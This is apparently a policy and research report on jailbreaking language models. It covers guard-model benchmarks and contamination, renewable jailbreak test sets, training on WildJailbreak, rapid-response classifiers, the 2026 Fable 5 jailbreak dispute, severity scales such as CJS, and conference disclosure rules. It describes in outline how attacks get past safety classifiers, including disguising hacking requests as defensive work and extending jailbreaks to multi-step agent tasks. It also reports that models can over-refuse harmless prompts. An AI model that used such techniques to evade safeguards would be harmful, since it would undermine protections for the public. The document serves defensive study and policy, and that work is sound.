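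It is harder to show how often this happens. Young compared ten guard models' accuracy on published prompts with their accuracy on 145 new ones. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts, by at least 6.5 percentage points. The accuracy of the best model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests that the models had been trained on the published prompts.

That may be part of the explanation, but the two groups of prompts also differ in other ways. The new prompts often present a harmful request as research or company business, which makes it harder to recognise. The published group also seems to include about 500 harmless prompts among its 1,300, whereas all but ten of the new prompts were harmful. A guard that let everything through would therefore score about 38% on the published prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of more than 30 points, even if it had never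 been trained on the published prompts.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop for another public detector. The detector's F1 score fell from 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data to 0.000 on JailbreakBench's requests. F1 is 1 if a detector catches every attack without false alarms and 0 if it catches none. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation, but JailbreakBench's requests are seed prompts with no attack applied. A detector trained to spot the wording of attacks might therefore miss them all even if it had memorised nothing.

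### BenchRisk

McGregor and colleagues built a scoring system, BenchRisk, to estimate how far people can rely on a benchmark. They reviewed the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 precautions against them. The risk of each problem is its severity, between 0 and 1, multiplied by its likelihood, which starts at 1. A benchmark earns points for the risk that its precautions remove.

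If developers can run a test as often as they like, they can keep adjusting a model until it passes. BenchRisk gives this problem a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, MLCommons's general safety benchmark, restricts repeated runs, which BenchRisk counts as reducing the likelihood by 0.7. This lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8), so AILuminate gets the difference, 0.56 points. A benchmark that anyone can run without limit gets no points for this problem.

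One of BenchRisk's five scores is for longevity, or how well a benchmark is protected against becoming less informative over time. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52, and the public version scored 9. No other benchmark scored above 28, and 20 of the 26 scored 11 or less.

These scores are expert estimates, not measured lifespans. The method also partly produces the finding, because a benchmark loses longevity points for publishing its prompts or judge. McGregor and colleagues looked for a link between longevity scores and how quickly models mastered each test, but only seven benchmarks had suitable data, which they call far too few to support a conclusion. They didn't score HarmBench or JailbreakBench. Some members of the team also helped create AILuminate, and the team acknowledges that the method may favour the benchmarks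 it examined first. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk for the claim that most public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity", which is a fair description of the scores but could easily be mistaken for a measurement.

McGregor and colleagues recommend private benchmarks mainly for people choosing a model, such as a hospital choosing a chatbot, who need a score that the developer couldn't have prepared the model for. They don't want every benchmark to become private, because researchers trying to improve models need to see individual questions.

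### Hidden and renewable tests

One compromise is to publish half of the test. AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided into a public practice set and an official scoring set that developers haven't seen. Outsiders can read the practice prompts to judge whether the requests are sensible, and developers can use them to find weaknesses in their models.

Comparing the two scores can also reveal whether a chatbot was trained on the practice questions. Suppose the bakery's chatbot protects all twenty recipes in the practice set but only twelve of twenty in the hidden set. If someone divided the recipes at random, the bakery probably trained its chatbot on the practice questions. If the hidden recipes were harder to protect, the gap is much weaker evidence of such training.

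Hidden test sets also become less reliable with repeated use. Entrants in the ARC-AGI contests ran about 10,000 evaluations over four years, and the test's creators suspect that the systems became fitted to it even though the questions stayed private. Each score reveals a little about which changes helped. Testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the questions there, so the testers have to trust the developer not to keep them.

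Another solution is to replace the prompts regularly. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, started with 200 seed prompts from HarmBench. They ran eight published attacks, four for single messages and four for longer conversations, against four small open-weight models. From the resulting large pool of attack prompts, they selected 500 for each version of the benchmark, mostly by choosing those that jailbroke the most models. They then tested the selected prompts on models not used in the selection.

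The best single-message version succeeded 81.8% of the time on average across ten models, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench's plain requests and 63.2% for WildJailbreak, a large public collection of attacks. A random selection from the same pool succeeded 53.1% of the time, so the choice of prompts mattered a lot. However, the strongest prompts weren't the best for comparing models, because a prompt that breaks nearly every model gives little information about which is safer. A version with prompts spread evenly over the 200 requests succeeded less often (73.3%) but separated the models better.

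A renewable test is useful only if its results stay comparable when the prompts change. Zhang and colleagues generated a new version that reused none of the original prompts, and it reversed the order of only 4 of the 45 pairs of models, a rank correlation of 0.82. A company's model might therefore rank about the same on a new test, but a small change in rank wouldn't mean much.

Their method doesn't fully solve the problem. The seed prompts and attacks are public, so a developer could run the same process and train on the results. The benchmark also covers only English and doesn't check whether a model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The benchmark was easy to build because other researchers had released their attack code. If everyone withheld code, renewing a benchmark this way would require private agreements with the creators of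 each attack.

### Training models on released jailbreaks

The best-documented example of a defence built from a released dataset comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), though it is now mostly of historical interest. The paper introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts paired with suitable responses. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, and several universities collected tactics from real conversations with chatbots and used language models to combine them into new attacks. They built the dataset because leading developers kept their safety training data private even when they released their models.

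WildJailbreak contains plain harmful requests, harmful requests disguised by an attack, and harmless counterparts of both. The harmless prompts teach a model not to refuse everything that looks suspicious. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on general data, with and without a sample of WildJailbreak:

| Training data | Success of WildJailbreak attacks | Success of older handwritten jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble attacks |
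|---|---|---|---|
| General data only, with refusals removed | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plus all four kinds of prompt | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plus harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

The fall to 1.7% overstates how well the defence works, because the same process generated the training and test attacks. The 14% for handwritten jailbreaks from another source better indicates how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks. Without the harmless prompts, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like attacks. If a release contains only successful jailbreaks, a developer who doesn't add harmless prompts could therefore build a chatbot that is safe but refuses too many harmless requests to be useful.

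The WildJailbreak researchers planned to make users accept terms and give a valid reason for wanting the dataset. According to Ai2's *Model Card for llama2-7b-WildJailbreak*, access to that model, which was trained on the dataset, is automatic once a user accepts the guidelines and fills in a form. This is convenient for researchers but would hardly stop anyone willing to lie. *GuidedBench*, a newer test set for jailbreaks, similarly asks people how they plan to use it. Ai2 also put the code for generating WildJailbreak's attacks on GitHub, so restricting the dataset can do little to keep its methods from attackers.

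Later studies still use WildJailbreak, mostly as a test. Its 63.2% success rate in Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests that its release hadn't made many newer models immune to it. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses 250 WildJailbreak test prompts to measure how models handle unfamiliar attacks. But the training set has been available since 2024, so the attacks may be familiar to models trained on it.

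### Blocking a class of attacks from a few examples

A developer may not need a dataset of that size. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence that was given just one successful example of each of six kinds of attack. A language model wrote 1,000 variations on each kind, and the researchers used these to retrain a classifier that screens requests. Averaged over three chat models, the attacks' success rate fell more than 240-fold. For altered versions that the defence hadn't been given, it fell more than 15-fold. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

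This is good evidence for Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks quickly, at least when the class is narrow. The altered versions closely resembled the original attacks, for example by using the same trick with a different code. The method also assumes that the developer notices a successful jailbreak afterwards. That assumption is reasonable when an attacker needs hundreds of answers, but weak when the attacker needs only a single set of weapons instructions.

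Newer systems apply the same idea repeatedly. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reached its best performance against each new wave of attacks after a median of two updates, and kept a median F1 of 85% on familiar prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a deployed guard model that went through six rounds of updates, each after a new threat was confirmed. According to the paper, too few researchers who publish a new attack also release prompts for testing defences against it.

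*GuardrailAgent* (2026) depends on public release more directly. It regularly searches for new jailbreak datasets, picks popular ones and adds them to its records without human help. It probably could not obtain a dataset that requires an access application. Relying on popularity is also risky, since an attacker could publish a mislabelled dataset and inflate its download count.

### Public artefacts or private access?

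Most of these defences need examples of attacks, but defenders can use examples sent to them privately as easily as published ones. Publication mainly helps defenders whom researchers would not think to contact, including small companies, people who build tools for open-weight models, and academics with a new idea for a classifier.

Gated access can serve many of them, but automatic approval keeps out few attackers, and careful vetting is likely to exclude researchers without a well-known employer.

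Researchers without access to the withheld attacks can't test their own defences against them or relabel responses that look wrong, and they may have to explain a half-formed idea to the organisation whose results they doubt. Benchmark maintainers could help by letting outsiders submit a defence, running the hidden attacks against it and returning only the score. They would need to limit the number of submissions, given what happened to ARC-AGI. Outsiders still couldn't see why a defence had failed.

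Young, who works in a university neuroscience department, could compare guard models from Meta, Google, Nvidia and others without needing the companies' approval, because the models and most of the prompts were public.

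## How severe must a finding be before details are withheld?

Few researchers want one rule for every jailbreak. A prompt that gets a cake recipe out of a bakery's chatbot needs less caution than one that gets help with a nerve agent, and many findings fall between the two. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed so sharply about one finding that the public lost access to a leading model for almost three weeks.

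### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is a restricted version of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Mythos can find several software flaws by itself and chain them together, potentially into a complete attack. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 to keep the public from using such abilities.

- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5.
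- 9–12 June: US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it, according to CNAS. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the US, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.
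- 30 June: The government lifted the order. It had already let some American organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.
- 1 July: Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier.

The government attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". According to an open letter from its critics, it justified the order by claiming that Fable 5 gave attackers more help than other models could. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that only "verbal evidence" supported it. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Anthropic also reproduced the same demonstrations in its own tests with weaker models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

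Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In her account, the researchers presented a security request as routine defensive programming. Fable 5 had to find the flaws to help, so an attacker could have used its answers to locate them. However, the technique didn't give access to Mythos's strongest abilities. She wrote that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was right about the effect on defenders, but Anthropic's new classifier stops nearly every use of the technique.

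Accounts also differ on what the researchers got from the model. Resilient Cyber describes code for exploiting flaws, whereas Moussouris describes scripts that the researchers made manually from the model's output to test repairs. The same script can be both, because a good way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

Every party had a stake in the dispute. Anthropic had a product offline and had chosen Moussouris to review the finding. She and about 100 other security professionals signed the open letter calling on the government to lift the order. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops its own models, and Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5 or when it first told Anthropic. The administration had taken an unprecedented step and would have looked foolish if the finding was routine. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded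 Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her might have helped provoke the order.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but that judgement is about the safeguards as a whole and doesn't show how dangerous this particular gap was.

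### Anthropic's draft scale

Developers can't treat every jailbreak as an emergency, because there will always be more of them. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The theorem doesn't show how hard the remaining prompts are to find, and a severity rating should reflect that difficulty, among other factors.

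For ordinary software flaws, the usual rating is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of something similar for jailbreaks that help with hacking, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It worked on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

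- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The score is lower if many of the model's answers are wrong and only an expert can pick out the good ones.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or attack tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
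- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The assessors add up the scores and convert the total into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the finding level 0. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger. Suppose the danger is the product of four factors, G, B, E and D, one for each axis. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

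log(G × B × E × D) = log G + log B + log E + log D

Anthropic describes its scale as "logarithmic in spirit", but assessors assign the points by judgement, and nobody has measured the factors behind them. As a result, a jailbreak that adds slightly to an attacker's abilities but is broad, easy to use and public can score as much as a secret, narrow one that gives experts a severe new capability.

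Assessors can partly correct for this by raising the final level above the calculated one. Anthropic suggests doing so when, for example, a single output is dangerous in itself, such as a hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, or when a jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with others. Assessors may never lower the level, which stops a developer from calculating an embarrassing result and then explaining it away. However, a developer who wanted a lower level could still give lower scores on the four axes.

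### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program used by a vast number of other programs. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbreak makes a model find the same flaw today, the gain is zero because every security scanner already detects it, and the finding drops to level 0.

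By this reasoning, Anthropic's tests on weaker models would put the Fable 5 finding at or near level 0. The government's response makes sense only if the gain was much larger. The scale would not have ended the dispute, but it might have narrowed it to whether other widely available models do the same work as reliably, which the two sides could test. A few reproduced demonstrations are a start, but they don't show that Haiku 4.5 would match a jailbroken Fable 5 on a large body of unfamiliar code.

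### How publication changes the score

Publicity about the software flaw lowers a jailbreak's score, as in the Log4Shell example, but publicity about the jailbreak itself raises it. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore move it up a level if the extra points take its total past the next threshold.

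Suppose the bakery researcher has a prompt that extracts all twenty secret recipes, and has told only the bakery. The prompt's discoverability score is zero. If the researcher posts the prompt online, that score immediately rises to the maximum, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. If the bakery then prints all the recipes in a cookbook, the capability gain and the severity level both fall to zero.

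A jailbreak scores lower on the scale while it is secret, so a researcher using the scale to decide on publication should grade it twice, once as things stand and once as if the prompt were public. If the technique is already circulating, the two grades will be the same and withholding it will achieve little. If the grades are far apart, an embargo is probably worthwhile.

The scale works badly for deciding whether to publish a model's harmful outputs. Suppose a jailbroken model finds an unknown flaw in hospital software and the researcher publishes the details. Attackers no longer need the jailbreak to learn about that flaw, so the jailbreak's capability gain falls, perhaps to zero if it could do nothing else. Its grade would then drop even though publishing the flaw caused harm.

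The draft is also ambiguous about jailbreaks that are both simple and secret. It gives full marks for discoverability to a technique "so easy to find that it might as well be public", but no marks to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. By Moussouris's account, Amazon's technique was simple, and at first it seems to have circulated only in private reports, so an assessor could have defended either score. Full marks would be more sensible, since one reporter's silence doesn't stop others from finding the same technique.

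Measured costs could replace some of this guesswork. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes FAR.AI's tests, which estimate the cost of using automated search to find any jailbreak that works reliably. But a particular technique could be much harder to find than the cheapest one.

### CNAS's alternative

CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's but treat publication differently.

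| What the assessor considers | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the unlocked help is, compared with what attackers can already get | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request the jailbreak works on | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, within one field or across several |
| Whether it works in one exchange, a long conversation or an extended task | No separate axis | Depth |
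| How much skill an attacker needs to use it | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How many attackers can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How to combine the axes | Add the scores, then raise the level if necessary | No formula |

A jailbreak's depth, meaning how long it keeps working, matters more as models take on longer tasks. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and within days extended it to tasks in which the model takes many steps on its own. A jailbreak that lasts through a long task might help an attacker use a flaw that one failing after a single answer might only reveal.

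Diffusion is the more useful axis for deciding what to publish. At the low end of CNAS's scale, only one sophisticated team can produce the jailbreak. Further up, less capable groups share methods. An openly published prompt rates higher than an openly published technique, so a jailbreak gets a lower rating if the researcher describes the method but withholds the prompt than if they publish both. On Anthropic's scale, both cases might get full marks for discoverability. Ease of weaponisation doesn't clearly separate them either, because assessors score it as if the attacker already had the "recipe".

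The distinction between technique and prompt is sound, but the two differ much more for complicated attacks than for simple ones. A one-sentence description of Amazon's technique is almost enough to reconstruct the prompt. A fixed step on a scale can't represent both cases, so the assessor would have to judge how much work the description leaves to the reader.

### Who should do the scoring

The developer knows the most about its model but also has the most to lose from a high severity score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and want other companies to join in, but they want outside oversight of the grading.

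CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. They would also "authorize public disclosure". CNAS doesn't make clear whether researchers would need the agencies' permission to publish or the agencies would decide only what the government releases. The difference matters because a permission requirement would let the government suppress research that embarrassed it, and would probably be challenged under the First Amendment.

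Government assessors would be more independent of developers, but the Fable 5 episode gives little reason to trust their neutrality. Commerce issued the order, and CAISI is part of Commerce, so CAISI's staff would have been contradicting their own department if they had publicly disagreed with it about the severity of the jailbreak.

Resilient Cyber would prefer an existing industry body, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. OWASP is already developing a broader rating for AI flaws, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article acknowledges that its writer is a founding member of that project. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency, so the scale would depend less on any one of them but still wouldn't be independent of the group.

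In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the rating grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. A shared rating would make it harder for one company to choose a standard that suits it, but developers would still be writing the standard for jailbreaks of their own models.

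There is a case for grading only those three things and recording separately whether the jailbreak is public. CVSS similarly gives each flaw a base score that doesn't depend on publicity, which assessors can then adjust for whether exploit code exists. A researcher could then see how much of a high rating came from the jailbreak itself and how much from its publication.

### Whether scorers would agree

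Nobody seems to have published a test of whether independent assessors give the same jailbreak the same CJS level. Such a test would be fairly cheap. Organisers could send fifty past findings, with the companies' names removed, to assessors from developers, government and universities, then calculate a weighted kappa, a relative of the agreement statistic that Young and Moody used for their prompt bank. The weighting would count a disagreement between levels 1 and 4 as worse than one between levels 3 and 4.

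Breadth and ease of weaponisation would probably be the simplest to measure, because an assessor can count the tasks on which a technique works and the number of tries it takes. Capability gain would be harder, because the assessor has to compare the jailbroken model with everything else an attacker could use, and a new open-weight model could change the result within a week.

People may disagree about whether a finding counts as a jailbreak at all. When a researcher claimed publicly to have jailbroken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. Anthropic's post about the scale uses a broader definition, under which some jailbreaks unblock only minor undesirable behaviour. The broader definition suits a severity scale much better,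 because the narrower one would leave level 0 empty. The narrower definition would also let a company dismiss a minor finding without grading it, so outsiders would never see it in the statistics.

### Hazards other than hacking

Anthropic designed its scale for hacking, where measuring capability gain is relatively easy. An assessor can run the jailbroken model and several weaker ones on the same code and count the flaws each finds. Nobody can safely check a pathogen recipe by following it, so for biological weapons the assessor would depend on experts' opinions of text that few people are allowed to see.

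Breadth can also be a misleading measure of severity outside hacking. A criminal attacking thousands of companies benefits from a technique that works on many kinds of software, but a terrorist may need good instructions for only one weapon. A jailbreak that produced only those instructions would score very low on breadth, so assessors would have to use their discretion to raise its grade to the right level.

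Attackers' expertise is the wrong measure of severity for some harms. Harassing messages take no skill to write, and their harm depends mostly on who receives them and how many are sent. MLCommons's criteria cover more of these cases, since they include how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be. CNAS's "unlocks" axis is also broad enough to include them, but CNAS gives few details on how to score it.

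Neither scale directly measures how many companies' models a jailbreak affects, which a researcher needs to know before agreeing to an embargo. *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an earlier scoring system from Mozilla's 0DIN project in which this is the first of three dimensions, called the "blast radius".

### From a severity level to a release decision

The history of CVSS suggests that a severity score alone is a poor basis for decisions. US government agencies used CVSS scores for years to set deadlines for repairing software. According to Resilient Cyber, research found that choosing which flaws to repair by severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, partly because attackers never use most flaws. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and can let organisations cover the same risk with about an eighth of the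 repair work. The US cyber security agency has replaced the CVSS-based deadlines with a decision framework that takes account of how people use the affected system and whether attackers are exploiting the flaw.

The severity of a jailbreak depends partly on what the model can do where it is deployed. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot that can only talk is a much smaller problem than one that can pay suppliers or change the company's servers, even if the same prompt works on both. A developer can't know every setting in which its customers use a model, so a single official severity grade will be too high for some settings and too low for others.

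Two jailbreaks with the same grade can also call for different release decisions. Suppose both are level 3, and one works on a model hosted by a single company that expects to block it within a month. The researcher can wait a month and then publish much of the detail. The other works on an open-weight model, where waiting a month would change very little, so the researcher has to decide now whether the prompt should ever be public. The grade also doesn't include the benefits of publication, such as letting others check the result or build a defence.

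By 15 June, three days into the shutdown, Moussouris had published the exact wording of Amazon's technique in a blog post, and the press had repeated it. On Anthropic's scale, that gave the technique the highest score for discoverability. But nobody could use it on Fable 5 while the model was offline, and if Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could already get the same help from weaker models. Publication also let other security experts judge whether the finding justified the government's order, a benefit that neither scale measures.

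## What conferences and hosting sites require, and what authors do

Katie Moussouris didn't need permission to post the wording of Amazon's technique, and most researchers who find a jailbreak don't need it either. Severity scales, embargoes and access tiers work only if the researcher chooses to use them. The main outside pressure comes from academic conferences, which can reject a paper, and from hosting sites, which can delete data and code. Conferences have this influence because computer scientists publish much of their most important work there.

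### The Menlo Report

Security conferences take most of their ethical guidance from the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the principles of the Belmont Report, written for medical research in the 1970s after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. There are four principles, and all of them apply to the bakery researcher:

- *Respect for persons* means getting informed consent and protecting vulnerable people. If some test prompts come from real customers' chats, those customers should have agreed.
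- *Beneficence* means weighing benefits against harms and reducing the harms. The researcher might publish the success rate but hold the prompt back until the bakery has fixed its chatbot.
- *Justice* means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly. A prompt that works on every small bakery's chatbot brings the researcher credit and leaves the bakeries with the repair bill.
- *Respect for law and public interest* means obeying the law and being open and accountable. Telling the bakery about the flaw belongs here.

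These principles give researchers things to consider, but they don't settle the argument about release. Supporters of open publication and supporters of secrecy can both appeal to beneficence, because they disagree about how large the benefits and harms are. The report is also ageing. In *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) note that the department has archived it without naming a replacement.

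University ethics boards are of limited help. Sri Ramulu and colleagues describe a study in which researchers, without asking Linux's developers, tested whether they could get security flaws accepted into the operating system. IEEE S&P, a leading conference, accepted the paper, and the researchers later withdrew it. Their university's board had decided that the study didn't involve human subjects. Most jailbreak studies have no human participants, so a board has even less reason to review them. Partly because of the Linux case, conferences set up their own ethics committees.

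### What the security conferences require

The four leading security conferences have all written ethics into their calls for papers, in different ways.

| Conference | Discussion of ethics | Telling developers | Sharing data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Appendix recommended | No deadline stated | Compulsory appendix that lists the artefacts or explains why they are missing |
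| IEEE S&P 2027 | Compulsory field in the submission form, and a section in accepted papers | By the rebuttal deadline, with rare exceptions | Strongly encouraged |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Compulsory appendix if the work raises ethical concerns | One of the steps the appendix may need to cover | Compulsory appendix, as at USENIX |
| NDSS 2027 | Optional section, but authors must address the harms of publishing | Authors should report serious flaws or discuss their plan to | Strongly encouraged after acceptance |

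All four can reject a paper on ethical grounds. NDSS says it may do so "regardless of scientific merit".

The rules have recently loosened slightly. For 2026, USENIX required every paper to include a stakeholder-based ethics analysis, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). For this analysis, the bakery researcher would list everyone the work affects, including customers, other businesses with the same chatbot and would-be thieves. The researcher would then describe the harms and benefits to each group, say what could reduce the harms, and explain the decision to go ahead. For 2027, USENIX still recommends an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. It expects most papers to use established methods that need little ethical analysis. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* still follows USENIX's 2026 policy.

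IEEE S&P has the firmest rule on disclosure. Authors must tell the affected companies by the rebuttal deadline, when their replies to reviewers are due. For the second round of 2026, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* set that deadline at 17 February and the deadline for final papers at 17 April, with immediate publication. A developer might therefore have had only two months' warning before publication. USENIX lets authors ask it to hold an accepted paper until the conference opens, which adds almost seven months for papers due in final form in January 2027.

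IEEE S&P applies its rule to any kind of vulnerability in a deployed system, which seems broad enough to include jailbreaks. Authors can still argue that they haven't found a vulnerability. Owiredu-Ashley gave this as a reason for not telling developers, writing that the ADVERSA study had identified "no novel technical vulnerability". A reviewer could reasonably accept or reject that argument.

One of CCS's scientific criteria may also make disclosure harder. Papers on attacks against machine learning must show that the attack is practical and general, for example by demonstrating that it works on more than one model. This makes scientific sense, because readers learn little from an attack that works on only one chatbot. But the criterion favours jailbreaks that affect several companies at once, which are the most dangerous to publish and take the most work to report.

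### When a duty to share meets a duty to limit harm

USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* for 2026 required authors to share their artefacts publicly and permanently, or have their paper rejected even after conditional acceptance. USENIX allowed exceptions for good reasons, and gave "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about) as an example. Without an exception, a jailbreak researcher would have had to publish attack code. USENIX's 2027 call accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep something private, and CCS accepts the danger of releasing adversarial methods prematurely.

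A researcher who withholds attack prompts should therefore be able to satisfy either conference, with some extra work. USENIX wants reviewers to see even private artefacts, in confidence, if at all possible. CCS encourages redacted or synthetic versions that still let reviewers judge the method, and warns that it may reject a paper if they can't evaluate a central claim. This is a fairly good compromise, because a few experts get access to the evidence and the researcher has to justify each omission to someone who can reject the paper.

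Anonymous review makes it hard to track who has a copy of attack code, and the exceptions don't solve this. Because authors and reviewers aren't supposed to know each other's identities, both conferences want artefacts on anonymous links that don't track visitors, and CCS forbids methods that would let authors "fingerprint" reviewers. These rules protect reviewers, but they also rule out two of the usual precautions for attack code, logging who downloaded the file and putting a different marker string in each copy. If the link leaked, the authors would probably never find out. Authors with dangerous material would do better to ask the organisers for a more secure way to submit it.

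IEEE S&P's rules on permanence can also conflict with promises to delete data. Its artefact reviewers, who check whether an accepted paper's code works, can accommodate delayed release for exploits under embargo but won't evaluate proprietary material that will never become public. They also won't accept GitHub as an artefact's final location, because it can't guarantee permanent access. Lasting access helps researchers repeat an experiment years later, but it suits a prompt dataset poorly if the maintainers have promised, as Young and Moody did, to delete text within thirty days of a complaint. The evaluation is optional, and researchers who skip it lose only a badge.

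### Machine-learning and language conferences

Many jailbreak papers go to machine-learning conferences instead. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, researchers should consider how others could misuse their work. Authors must also submit a checklist with each paper, which includes a question about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. They can answer "no" if they justify it. The conference's dataset track has stronger expectations of openness. Reviewers should be able to get the data without writing to the authors, along with a description in the Croissant metadata format.

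The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, has a similar checklist. It covers risks, licences, intended uses and offensive content, but has no separate question about whether the authors told an affected developer.

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacks against language technology and defences against them. Of these, 41 (51%) didn't discuss ethics at all, and none declared any coordinated disclosure. The lack of disclosure is partly harmless, because many of the papers tested old or home-made models. But papers that tested newer commercial models, such as OpenAI's, also didn't mention whether the researchers had told the company.

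Lent and colleagues also criticise the 36% of papers without usable public code, because defenders have to rebuild the attack before they can protect themselves. Another team, whose audit is described below, treated publishing attack code as a possible danger and withholding it for security reasons as a precaution. A jailbreak researcher who kept code private for security reasons would therefore do badly on one audit and well on the other. Conferences that want to grade papers on responsible release would first have to decide whether withholding attack code counts as a fault or a precaution.

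### Hosting sites

GitHub, where researchers put much of their code, allows people to post exploits for research. It forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as outages or lost data. In rare cases of widespread abuse, it can restrict research code that attackers are fetching from the site. GitHub adopted this policy in 2021, after it removed a researcher's exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email software. Critics suspected favouritism because Microsoft owns GitHub.

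GitHub's policy doesn't fit jailbreaks well. If someone uses a published prompt to get hacking code and attacks a hospital with it, the harm is technical, but the prompt is two steps removed from the attack. If they use the prompt to get weapons instructions instead, the harm isn't technical, and GitHub would have to rely on its more general rules.

Hugging Face leaves gating to dataset owners, but it has occasionally restricted access itself. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. It hosts 0DIN's weekly file of jailbreaks, however, so it evidently doesn't object to jailbreak prompts as such.

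Neither removal involved a jailbreak, and both came after other people had had time to copy the material. Hosting rules are therefore most useful against plainly illegal material, and less useful for judging whether a particular attack prompt should have been posted.

### An audit of 54 papers

Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 to see what they reported about ethics. Many papers mentioned approval from an ethics board, the protection of participants or responsible disclosure, but discussion of whether the benefits outweighed the harms was lacking.

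In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) looked more closely at a field nearer to jailbreaking, auditing 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that presented AI agents for breaking into computer systems. They found 35 through a database of mostly peer-reviewed work and the other 19, all preprints, by following citations of two early papers. They derived eleven things to look for from the Menlo Report and the conferences' 2026 rules, adding their own question about future models.

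| What Happe and Cito looked for | What the 54 papers reported |
|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 37% had a titled section, and another 31% discussed ethics elsewhere |
| Who is affected, and who benefits | All named at least one group, and 56% named two or more |
| Harms weighed against benefits | 44% mentioned both, and 7% weighed them and justified going ahead |
| Risk of misuse | 57% recognised it |
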